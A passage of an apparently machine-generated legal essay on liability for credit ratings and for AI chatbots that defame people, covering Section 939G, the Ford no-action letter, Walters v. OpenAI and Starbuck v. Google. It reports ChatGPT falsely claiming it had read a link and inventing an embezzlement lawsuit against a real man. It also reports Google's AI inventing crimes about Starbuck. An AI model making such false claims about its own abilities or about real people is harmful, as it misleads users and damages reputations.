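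The other change concerns what investors must put in their complaint. In a private fraud suit for damages, they normally have to set out specific facts that strongly suggest the defendant was dishonest or reckless. They generally have to do this before they can demand the defendant's documents, because the statute delays such demands until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss. An investor who suspects that analysts doubted a rating will rarely have the analysts' emails at that stage.

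Under the exception in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–4*, an investor suing a rating agency can instead point to the checks it skipped. The complaint is sufficient if it supports a strong inference that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to do either of two things:

- reasonably investigate the facts that its own rating method relied on
- obtain reasonable verification of those facts from competent sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter

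The agency does not have to carry out an audit, and can check a sample. S&P used ABN Amro's volatility figure for the Rembrandt notes without checking it, which is the kind of failure Congress had in mind. An investor suing under American law could have based a complaint on that, but would have had to show recklessness and not just carelessness.

The exception has limits. It applies "for purposes of pleading", so investors who get past a motion to dismiss may still have to prove at trial that the agency meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. It also holds the agency to its own method, so an agency with a crude method that uses few facts has few facts to check.

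In Section 939A, Congress told federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* describes this as a response to the worry that investors relied too much on a few fallible firms. The change also helps the opinion defence, because a firm can more plausibly call a rating an opinion when no bank has a legal duty to act on it. Regulators were slow to comply. The SEC did not remove ratings from Regulation M, its rules against manipulating the price of new securities, until June 2023. Bradshaw, in a law review note from about 2020, found that regulators still relied substantially on ratings.

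The last of the four provisions, Section 939G, concerned expert liability.

### Consent, inclusion and due diligence

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public must first file a registration statement, including the prospectus that investors receive, with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the securities can sue if any part of the registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* allows them to sue everyone who signed it, every director, the underwriters and certain experts. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document.

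Experts join that list only if they consent. When a company quotes or summarises an expert's report in its registration statement, Rule 436 requires it to file the expert's written consent, as the eCFR's *Consents required in special cases* sets out. An auditor who signs a consent accepts liability for the accounts it audited, but not for the rest of the statement, such as the company's description of its factories.

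The expert can still avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that its part of the registration statement was true when the statement took effect. The company selling the securities does not have this due diligence defence. Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024) adds that a defendant can avoid damages by showing that the securities lost value for a reason other than the misstatement.

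The main difference between a Section 11 claim and an ordinary negligence claim is the burden of proof. Under Section 11, S&P would have had to prove that it had been careful, whereas the Australian councils had to prove that it had been careless about volatility.

Rating agencies did not face any of this, because the SEC had exempted them. Under Rule 436(g), a company could print a rating from a nationally recognised agency in its prospectus without filing a consent, and the agency did not count as an expert. Morgan Lewis connects the exemption to the view, long dominant, that ratings were opinions and therefore protected speech. In Section 939G, Congress declared that the rule "shall have no force or effect". (The eCFR still printed the dead rule in June 2026.)

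### Three days in July

Congress had not required the agencies to consent to having their ratings appear in registration statements, and Fitch, S&P, Moody's and a smaller agency, DBRS, all indicated that they would not. They were still willing to rate bonds. But Section 11 lets buyers recover up to the price they paid, so an agency that consented for a billion-dollar sale would have risked a very large liability for a comparatively tiny fee.

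Most corporate borrowers could leave the rating out, but issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as mortgages or car loans, could not. If a sale depended on a rating, as these sales did in practice, SEC rules known as Regulation AB required the issuer to disclose that fact, the minimum rating and the agency's name. Issuers now needed the agency's consent to include a rating and broke the rules if they omitted it.

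On Wednesday, July 21, the day Obama signed the Act, Ford's lending arm reportedly pulled a sale of $1.08 billion of bonds backed by car loans. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* gives that date, but Morgan Lewis says the sale collapsed on Thursday.

Section 939G took effect that Thursday, and the Ford company wrote to the SEC asking for temporary relief. Meredith Cross, who ran the SEC division that reviews these filings, announced the same day that a letter was coming. Her staff issued the no-action letter that evening, saying they would not recommend enforcement against issuers of asset-backed securities that left ratings out of their prospectuses. The relief covered sales that began before January 24, 2011.

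On Friday, Fitch published its reasons for refusing. It wrote that ratings depend on predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts", and that it would not consent until it understood the liability involved. Ford sold its bonds before the end of the month.

The market was closed for a day or two, and few issuers were using it at the time, two years after the mortgage crash, as Cross (2010) acknowledged in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*. The SEC staff were more worried about what would happen if the rating agencies held out. In November, four months into the six-month relief, the agencies were still refusing, and the staff extended it "pending further notice". Without the extension, the director of the industry's trade group said, "the entire public securitization market would have closed in late January", according to Asset Securitization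 Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*.

The staff did not revive Rule 436(g) and could not have overruled Congress, so an agency that consented would still be an expert. But issuers no longer had to print the ratings, so they no longer needed the agencies' consent. The agencies kept rating the bonds and collecting fees, and investors could still find out the ratings, but nobody could sue the agencies as experts.

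The staff's advice to other companies shows that Section 939G would have had gaps even without the Ford letter. According to *SEC Responds Quickly to Concerns Over Dodd-Frank Nullification of Securities Act Rule* (Hamilton, 2010), a company did not need consent to mention its rating when discussing its borrowing costs, or to put the rating in a press release or in certain supplementary sales documents. Rule 436 covers only registration statements and formal prospectuses, so a corporate borrower could advertise its rating without making the agency an expert.

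### Attempts to withdraw the letter

The letter has had critics from the start. In March 2011 the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, which had welcomed the Act for imposing a "duty of competence" on agencies, wrote to the SEC about the Ford letters. In January 2022 ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to rescind the November letter. They argued in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) that it contradicted the plain words of Section 939G and that investors had lost an important remedy against inflated ratings. A year later the Consumer Federation of America and others petitioned for its repeal. In the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* in June 2023, a commissioner suggested that the SEC could review whether the letter "strikes the right balance".

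A House committee went further and passed a bill to restore the agencies' exemption, as GlobalCapital's *Congress set to replace liability loophole* reported, but the bill never became law. Congress left Section 939G in place when it last amended the Act, in July 2025.

The letter therefore still appears to be in effect in 2026. The SEC's copy of *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) carried no notice of withdrawal in October 2025, and there has been no sign of one since. The staff meant the arrangement to be transitional, but it has lasted sixteen years.

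William Harrington, a campaigner on credit ratings, has made a more serious allegation. He wrote that Michael Piwowar, then an SEC commissioner, told a conference in 2015 that the SEC had asked Ford to request the letter (Harrington, 2023). Harrington was reporting a remark he had heard, and Piwowar became a commissioner only in 2013, three years after the letter. The speed of the reply suggests that the staff expected Ford's request, but regulators often discuss such letters with a company before it writes.

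The best argument for the letter came from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. It argued that without relief, issuers would sell their bonds privately to large institutions, with less disclosure to investors and regulators. Section 11 does not apply to private sales, so investors would have lost the protection of registration without gaining a claim against the agencies.

This argument depends on the agencies continuing to refuse consent, which was never tested because the staff granted relief on the day the law took effect. The agencies had little reason to consent while relief was available, but they could have refused for a long time without it, since they would still have earned fees for rating private sales. The staff could reasonably have decided not to risk a long refusal in 2010, when credit was scarce. It is harder to see why they have never since tried to end the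 relief, for example by announcing an end date several years ahead so that agencies and insurers could prepare.

Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that regulators "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". In this case Congress deserves some of the blame, because it made the agencies' liability depend on their own written consent and gave everyone one day to adapt.

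### What consent would have meant after Omnicare

In 2010 the rating agencies could fairly say that they did not know what liability they would be accepting. Section 11 covers untrue statements of fact, and the agencies said that their ratings were opinions. The Supreme Court did not explain how Section 11 applies to opinions until 2015, in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*.

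Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from the manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The Sixth Circuit let the claim go ahead, reasoning that the opinion was wrong. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be mistaken, but she described three ways an opinion can still create liability.

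Anyone who writes "we believe our contracts are lawful" asserts at least one fact, that they hold that belief, so the statement is false if they do not.

**The opinion contains a false fact.** Kagan imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the best picture because they use a patented technology that rivals lack. If the company doesn't use that technology, the statement is false even if she sincerely believes the picture is the best.

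An opinion may mislead by omission if it leaves out facts about its basis. A reasonable investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law will assume that the company made some serious inquiry. The statement may therefore mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if it knew that the government disagreed.

The Court limited the claim based on omissions. A company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, because investors know that opinions involve weighing evidence. Investors who sue must identify particular facts about what the speaker did or knew, and the judge must read the opinion together with any hedges and disclaimers. But the Court also thought that investors do not expect a registration statement to contain "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments".

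Even if the agencies had consented, a default on an AAA bond would not by itself have made them liable under this test, and they could still have raised a due diligence defense. The test would probably have applied to ratings, since the Second Circuit applied it to an auditor's report a year after *Omnicare*.

Some of the conduct in the earlier cases would have been legally risky, though. If S&P had consented to having its AAA rating of the second Rembrandt series printed in an American registration statement, investors could have argued that the rating implied an analysis S&P had not done. The Ohio pension funds lost because they had nothing to suggest that the agencies disbelieved their ratings. Under *Omnicare* they could also have sued over missing analysis, but they would have needed to point to specific omissions for specific bonds, not just criticize the agencies' models in general.

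The agencies could also have argued that the First Amendment limited their expert liability for ratings, since Section 11 does not require proof of any state of mind, while public figures who sue newspapers must prove actual malice. Courts have not had to decide the question because the agencies never consented.

### Europe's rule does not depend on consent

The European Union took a different approach in 2013, when it added Article 35a to its regulation on credit rating agencies. Investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency commits one of the breaches listed in the regulation, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. The list includes failing to manage conflicts of interest and failing to use rigorous methods. Gross negligence is roughly a serious departure from ordinary care, though Article 35a leaves the exact meaning to national law.

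Article 35a is in some ways weaker than Section 11. The claimant must provide accurate and detailed evidence of the breach, whereas under Section 11 the expert must prove its own diligence. An investor must also show that it relied on the rating reasonably, and ordinary carelessness by the rating agency is not enough for liability. Investors seem to have rarely used Article 35a, and claimants in different countries may face different rules on what counts as damage.

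An agency cannot avoid the EU rule by refusing a signature, because the duty comes with issuing ratings in the EU. It may limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it, and a complete exclusion has no legal effect. The large agencies continued to rate European borrowers, perhaps partly because gross negligence is a lenient standard, but also because escaping the rule would have required them to stop issuing ratings in the EU.

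### If AI developers could refuse too

Suppose Congress copied Section 939G for the lending tool in the previous section, which summarises applicants' finances for banks. The developer would be liable as an expert whenever a bank named its model, with the developer's consent, in documents for investors who bought the loans. The developer would refuse consent, so banks would use the tool without naming it, and investors would know less than before about how the banks chose their borrowers. If another regulation required banks to name the model, they would have to stop selling such loans or persuade a regulator to suspend the rule, as Ford did.

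Refusing consent cost the agencies almost nothing, because issuers still paid them. If liability came with selling the tool to lenders, as it comes with issuing ratings under Article 35a, a developer could avoid it only by giving up the revenue. Competition also makes a joint refusal less likely than it was among four rating agencies, because a developer that had tested its tool properly could accept liability and take its rivals' customers.

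Some developers would still withdraw, and that would sometimes be a good result. Harrington thinks that agencies facing expert liability would have stopped rating several kinds of risky product, which is much of what he wanted. If a lending tool misstates the debts of one self-employed applicant in seven, a careful developer should stop offering it for self-employed applicants. It can do this by making the model decline certain questions, without changing the rest of the service.

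Developers could also withdraw useful services whose errors are rare but cause large losses. A chatbot that explains a loan agreement to someone who can't afford a lawyer may be worth having despite occasional errors, but its developer earns very little from each answer. Liability for every careless mistake could easily lead the developer to make the chatbot refuse such questions. A standard closer to gross negligence would reduce that risk. So would a due diligence defence, because the developer could keep the service running as long as it tested the model for that use and fixed the faults it found. Users who are refused might also run a freely downloadable model themselves, leaving no defendant able to pay damages.

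Some duties in the Dodd-Frank Act did not depend on the rating agencies' consent. Congress told the SEC to make registered agencies disclose the assumptions and data behind their ratings, and notify users when they find a significant error in a method. An AI developer under a similar duty to tell banks about faults in its lending tool could not avoid it by keeping its name out of the banks' documents. It would also find it harder to argue that it had not known about a fault.

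## Walters v. OpenAI: the warning defence succeeds

Warnings helped OpenAI far more than they had helped the rating agencies. Courts in California and Australia were not swayed by the notices from Moody's and S&P, and the American judges who ruled for the agencies mostly had other reasons. On May 19, 2025, Tracie Cason, a state trial judge in Gwinnett County, Georgia, gave OpenAI summary judgment against the radio host Mark Walters. (Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when the facts that matter are not genuinely disputed.) According to the Dallas Bar Association (2026), hers was the first court to decide these questions about chatbots and defamation.

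### Ninety minutes with ChatGPT

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. He already had the foundation's press release and a link to the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, then opened a new chat and pasted only the link.

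The version he was using could not open links, and it answered that it couldn't. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary that did not mention Ferguson and described embezzlement by an unnamed officer of the foundation. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the officer as Mark Walters, who had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. Walters had never been an officer of the foundation, and nobody had accused him of stealing from it. When Riehl asked for the full complaint, ChatGPT composed one with its own case number, according to Walters's court filing, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted.

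Riehl looked up the number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He searched for news of the embezzlement and found none. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, and its reply gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, twenty months before the foundation sued. Finally he called Alan Gottlieb, who ran the foundation and was supposedly suing Walters, and Gottlieb told him the story was made up. This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters both typed in the same prompts, but the accusation did not come back.

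Riehl had twice agreed to terms of use stating that ChatGPT's output might not reflect "real people, places, or facts". A similar warning appeared under the text box throughout the chat. He also testified that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew at once that the summary was wrong. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted the same deposition to argue the opposite. Riehl had found the text "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Both accounts could be right, because Riehl knew immediately that ChatGPT was not describing the Ferguson complaint but wondered for a while whether it had found a different lawsuit against his friend. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote and replied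 that no reasonable user would have thought so.

### Why Walters lost

Cason ruled for OpenAI on meaning, on fault and on damages, and any one of these rulings would have ended the case.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that Georgia treats a statement as defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. He had its answers about the link and the cutoff date, as well as the warnings, which he knew from experience were accurate. She also found that he had not believed the accusation.

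Cason applied the reasonable-reader test and did not call the output an opinion. Everyone agreed that the accusation was false, and court records could prove it. She found that Riehl had good reason not to take a factual-looking sentence as fact. An opinion defence depends mainly on what kind of statement the model has made, whereas OpenAI's argument depended much more on who was reading. The same sentence could therefore be defamatory in someone else's chat, even though it was not in Riehl's.

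OpenAI relied mainly on cases in which cautious wording had protected the speaker. In one, a company had said that in its "opinion" its opponent's lawsuit was a device to avoid payment. In another, a Better Business Bureau had advised caution in dealing with an organisation. Walters answered that those speakers had offered opinions or advice, whereas OpenAI had attached a generic disclaimer to something it presented as fact. The text about him did read as fact, since it named the parties to a lawsuit and set out the charges as a legal summary would. Riehl's reasons to doubt it came from elsewhere on the page and in the chat. In *Milkovich*, the caption "TD Says" was also outside the disputed text, and it did not protect the sports column.

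One step in Cason's reasoning looks weak. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as writing that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people verify a claim because they think it might be true. A reader who checks an accusation of embezzlement has understood it as an accusation, even if he has not yet decided whether to believe it. Riehl's testimony that he suspected Walters supports this view, and on summary judgment a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion. A different judge might have left the question to a jury.

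On fault, Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. He had admitted that his programme drew 1.2 million people for each quarter of an hour. Walters objected that nobody had been debating embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's false output, and that a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by creating the controversy. The objection is reasonable, but Cason looked at his role in the wider debate over gun rights. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, which in her view required evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the output Riehl received was probably false. He had no such evidence.

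Cason added that Walters had not shown even negligence, the lower standard for private people. Georgia measures negligence in defamation by what a reasonable publisher with the ordinary skills of the profession would have done. Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report on that question, as Lambert notes. His lawyer argued instead that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up falsehoods about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. She answered that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

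Cason held that Walters could not recover presumed damages. Georgia law presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, but Walters had rebutted the presumption by testifying that he was not claiming to have been harmed. He had also told friends about the "massive publicity" the case brought him. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a plaintiff seeking them to ask for a correction before suing, and he had not asked. Walters argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth.

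### What the warnings and the expert each contributed

Cason relied on the warnings as evidence that Riehl should not have taken the text as fact and that OpenAI had been careful. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes her as finding reasonable care because of OpenAI's "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucination and its "robust and recurrent warnings to users". She did not say whether the warnings alone would have been enough. If they were, companies could have less reason to improve accuracy, because better training costs far more than a warning.

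Walters's lawyers tried to use the same warnings against OpenAI, arguing that it was hard to imagine a defendant that had shown more awareness of spreading falsehoods. They also quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". None of this evidence concerned the specific output, so it could not prove actual malice.

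The evidence of OpenAI's efforts came from its own expert, Christopher Jules White. He described how OpenAI trained its models on large amounts of data and then adjusted them using human feedback. In his view, all the major models could hallucinate, and a company could not feasibly check answers for accuracy as the model wrote them. Walters hired no expert to contradict him. Cason's finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care therefore rested on one side's evidence, and a plaintiff with their own expert might get a different result.

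Such an expert would probably ask whether a different design would have prevented the error. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a law clinic at New York University urged Cason to take this approach. The clinic thought both parties had taken all-or-nothing positions. In Riehl's chat, ChatGPT correctly said that it could not open the link, then produced a summary anyway when he pasted the link again. An expert could have run the same kind of prompt thousands of times, measured how often the model abandoned a correct refusal, and estimated the cost of fixing it. Walters's side did nothing like this, whereas the Australian councils won partly because their experts could show how S&P's rating changed when they corrected one input.

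Even with better evidence, the standard favours large companies. Goldman's blog points out that a market leader more or less sets the industry standard by which judges will measure it. Developers without OpenAI's resources could find the standard harder to meet.

### The neighbourhood gossip

Walters's brief compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…." It argued that libel law would look very different if a scattering of disclaimers were enough to avoid liability.

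In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Eugene Volokh had reached a similar view. He relies on the rule that someone who repeats a libel is liable even if they express disbelief, and also on the exceptions to that rule. The law lets people pass on some rumours to those who need to hear them, so a man may tell a friend he has heard that her employee is a thief. Volokh argues that nobody would need this exception if admitting uncertainty were already a defence.

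The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* also argues against blaming the reader. It imagines an unreliable gossip paper that reports a rumour that a doctor was convicted of child molestation. Some patients believe it and leave. They may be gullible, but changing doctors is lawful, so the doctor can only sue the paper. The law already accounts for unreasonable readers by asking how a reasonable one would take the statement. It does not excuse a publisher on the ground that its readers should have known better than to trust it.

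Clay Calvert defends Cason's ruling in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). He thinks it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. If a journalist prints an accusation the chatbot invented, the victim is more likely to win a suit against the newspaper than against the developer. This reasoning works well enough when the user is a journalist, but an employer who rejects a job applicant because of a chatbot's answer has published nothing, so the applicant would have only the developer to sue.

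In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh sets out what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for developers, that a chatbot's answer is a first attempt at research, which the user then checks. The law protects people who report suspicions to the police for a similar reason, because it is the police's job to investigate. Volokh replies that many users will stop at the first answer, especially when they have little at stake. A patient who reads an invented malpractice finding will choose another doctor, and enough such decisions could ruin a practice. Protected reports to officials also generally come with safeguards, such as punishment for deliberate lies and a chance for the accused to respond, which a chatbot user's private search lacks.

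Riehl fits the first-stab theory almost perfectly, so Cason's decision seems right for him but tells us little about other users. How reasonable people read chatbot answers is partly a question of fact, and it changes over time. In May 2023 ChatGPT was six months old and could not look anything up. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects Cason's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. Volokh predicted the same as chatbots become more reliable, so a general warning may protect a developer less as its product improves. Many chatbots now search the web, and their developers will often be unable to point to a cutoff date or a failed attempt to open a link.

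A general notice is in one respect weaker than the gossip's caveat, which at least attaches the doubt to a particular rumour. ChatGPT's answer that it could not open the link was more specific, and it would have been excellent evidence for OpenAI if ChatGPT had not then claimed to have read the document. Riehl testified that the later claims persuaded him to disbelieve the earlier answer.

### How far the ruling reaches

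Cason is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts. Walters's lawyer said afterwards that they were considering their options, and Tedone's review in July 2026 mentions no appeal. Sixteen months before this ruling, Cason had refused to dismiss the case, in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024), which gave no reasons. She seems to have thought that a claim like this could succeed in principle, but Walters lost once both sides had gathered their evidence.

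*Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls the ruling's grounds narrow and lists harder situations, such as users who don't know that chatbots hallucinate and false statements that reach millions of people. Courts still have to decide whether a developer counts as the publisher of what its model writes. OpenAI argued in a footnote that an erroneous output from software is not a publication under Georgia law, but Cason's three grounds did not depend on that argument.

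Newer plaintiffs are also bringing different complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) covers what it counts as the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries exaggerated the allegations in real documents. A reader who can see that the document exists has less reason to suspect the summary. In a suit against Google, a Delaware court has since treated *Walters* as a different sort of case.

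Walters might well have lost in England too, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks a claimant would struggle to do that when only one person read the statement and that person did not believe it. An English judge could decide the case on that basis without giving any weight to the warnings.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that an advertiser, instead of Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about Walters, with the same notice under the text box. The advertiser knows nothing about the foundation, receives the embezzlement story as a direct answer, and cancels a contract with Walters's show. OpenAI could then rely only on its general warnings, and a jury could reasonably find that the advertiser took the answer as fact. Walters could also claim a loss. He would still probably lose, because as a public figure he would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew the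 statement was false, and nobody did. Colin Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, would do better in the same situation. As a private person he would only have to prove negligence, though he would need an expert to testify about what a careful developer would have done.

The warnings that Cason emphasised were probably not decisive on these facts. Without them, Riehl would still have had the press release, his past experience of invented answers and ChatGPT's contradictory replies about the link, and Walters would still have suffered no harm. OpenAI would have lost half of its evidence of care, but Walters would also have lost much of his evidence that OpenAI knew its product was unreliable. Warnings matter more in the advertiser's case, where the reader has little else to go on.

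The question of fault would be different if Walters had written to OpenAI in April 2023 with proof that ChatGPT was accusing him of embezzlement, and OpenAI had done nothing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that a company that receives such a complaint and lets the model keep producing the accusation is acting knowingly or recklessly. He compares it to a newspaper that lost in the Supreme Court after its staff didn't bother to listen to tapes that could have cleared the man it accused. Bookshops can also be liable for a libellous book once somebody has told them what is in it.

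Volokh proposes that the company keep a list of claims it knows to be false and check the model's answers against it before users see them. He accepts that this filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences, but thinks reasonable steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. He would not require the company to investigate when someone disputes an accusation that the model accurately repeated from a credible source. An invented lawsuit is much easier to check, because a court's records will show whether it exists.

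Complaining to OpenAI would not have won Walters his case, because Riehl would still have disbelieved the story and Walters would still have suffered no loss. A complaint would help most when a false claim keeps returning, as James Keene alleges about Google's summaries of his past. When Riehl and Walters repeated the prompts the next day, ChatGPT did not name Walters again. A person harmed by an error that appears only once cannot complain before the damage is done, so they would have to show that the developer was negligent from the start.

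## Google's warning defence in the United States and Germany

Robby Starbuck, a conservative filmmaker and activist from Tennessee, complained to Google about its chatbots for almost two years before he sued, whereas Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Starbuck filed a $15 million defamation suit in Delaware on October 22, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Google relied on its accuracy warnings, much as OpenAI had. It has also relied on warnings in Illinois and on a related argument in Munich.

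### What Starbuck told Google

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court accepted Starbuck's allegations as true for the time being, as the law required. Starbuck alleged that in December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a notorious white supremacist and would argue for his execution if a user asked. He posted about this on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Starbuck posted again that month, after Google had merged Bard into its newer Gemini. He sent written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

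Starbuck is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Several described accusations of sexual assault. Others attributed to him a 2001 assault conviction and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and four placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The last described him shooting a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of this was true. On the day he sued, a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", but the 22 answers date from 2025.

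Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's answers about itself. These included a count of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him, and a description of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to a count of what it has told other people, or to its developer's motives, so both answers may well be hallucinations too. Google similarly objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these answers when most of his complaint was about false ones.

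### Three grounds for dismissal

Google filed a motion to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication or actual malice. Such a motion asks a judge to end a case at the start because the plaintiff would have no claim even if the allegations were true. Google assumed for the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

Damages were the simplest issue. Google argued that Tennessee law applied, under which a plaintiff cannot rely on presumed harm to reputation. Adams found that she did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because emotional distress counts as harm in Tennessee. Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family, and police had recently arrested someone for threatening to kill him.

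Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified who received the answers. He had described two people who approached him in 2025, one who asked whether the assault allegations were true and another who believed he had joined the riot. Adams held that he did not have to name them yet. For the remaining answers, she relied on a figure of 2.8 million users given by Google's AI, reasoning that it might track its users and might have counted correctly. This is the weakest part of her opinion, because it lets a plaintiff support a claim by questioning a chatbot until it produces the answer he needs. Without that figure, Starbuck could still have relied on the two people, but his case would have been much smaller. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would eventually have to testify.

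Google argued that, because of its warnings, no reasonable person would rely on the answers, and it treated such reliance as part of publication. It also argued that the warnings showed it had not acted with malice. Adams would not consider the warnings. Starbuck had not mentioned any in his complaint, and Google had not attached a copy. Google asked her to take judicial notice, which lets a judge accept an indisputable fact without evidence. She refused because she could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

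A warning helps a company less if the company has to prove these things, because much of a defence's value lies in ending a case early. If a court considers the warning only after the parties have gathered evidence, Google must first go through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees.

Google also cited Cason's ruling for OpenAI, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. Cason had ruled after discovery, with testimony from the only reader and from an expert whom Walters did not contradict. She had also relied on the reader's disbelief, whereas the Delaware test is whether a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not whether anyone believed it. The accusations also differed, since Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product could hallucinate, while Starbuck alleged that Google had designed its AI to defame him and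 had ignored his complaints. Google could cite no case on whether a warning is a defence to a claim of deliberate falsehood.

### How notice could prove actual malice

Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. When a plaintiff sues an organisation, the knowledge or recklessness that this requires must belong to the people responsible for the publication, such as the reporter and editor at a newspaper. Starbuck points to the employees who received his complaints. When he sued, The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that the malice at issue would be Google's, not the AI's.

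Adams said one way Starbuck might prove this was to show that his notices listed the same false claims and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She did not know whether this had happened, because neither side had shown her the notices. Google objected that the notices had gone to its lawyers rather than its engineers. She replied that many people at Google build and manage its AI, and that she could not assume the lawyers had no responsibility for its output.

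The contents of the notices could matter a great deal at trial. Starbuck sent them before any of the 22 answers appeared, so he cannot have quoted those answers, but he may have reported the same accusations. If he told Google in July that its AI was inventing a role for him in the Capitol riot, Google would have trouble explaining why the AI made that claim four times in August. The shooting accusation appears only once, in October, and perhaps nobody had told Google about it. Starbuck would then have to argue that Google knew its AI kept inventing crimes for one named person. That is more specific than knowing that chatbots hallucinate but less specific than knowing that a particular story is false, and no court has decided whether it is enough. It seems fair to ask why Google did not stop its AI from answering questions about Starbuck's criminal record.

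Adams thought the invented sources in the answers could also be evidence of actual malice. But her precedents concerned human writers. A reporter who makes up a source knows it is made up, while a model's invented citation does not show what anyone at Google knew.

Adams let Starbuck's claim proceed but did not find that Google had defamed him. Delaware's rules required her to allow the claim if success was reasonably conceivable, a test she described as close to mere possibility. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible even at this stage, and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules" in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Claims Journal (2026) correctly reported that Adams had put off the new legal questions, since Google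 had chosen not to contest the main one.

### The Illinois case

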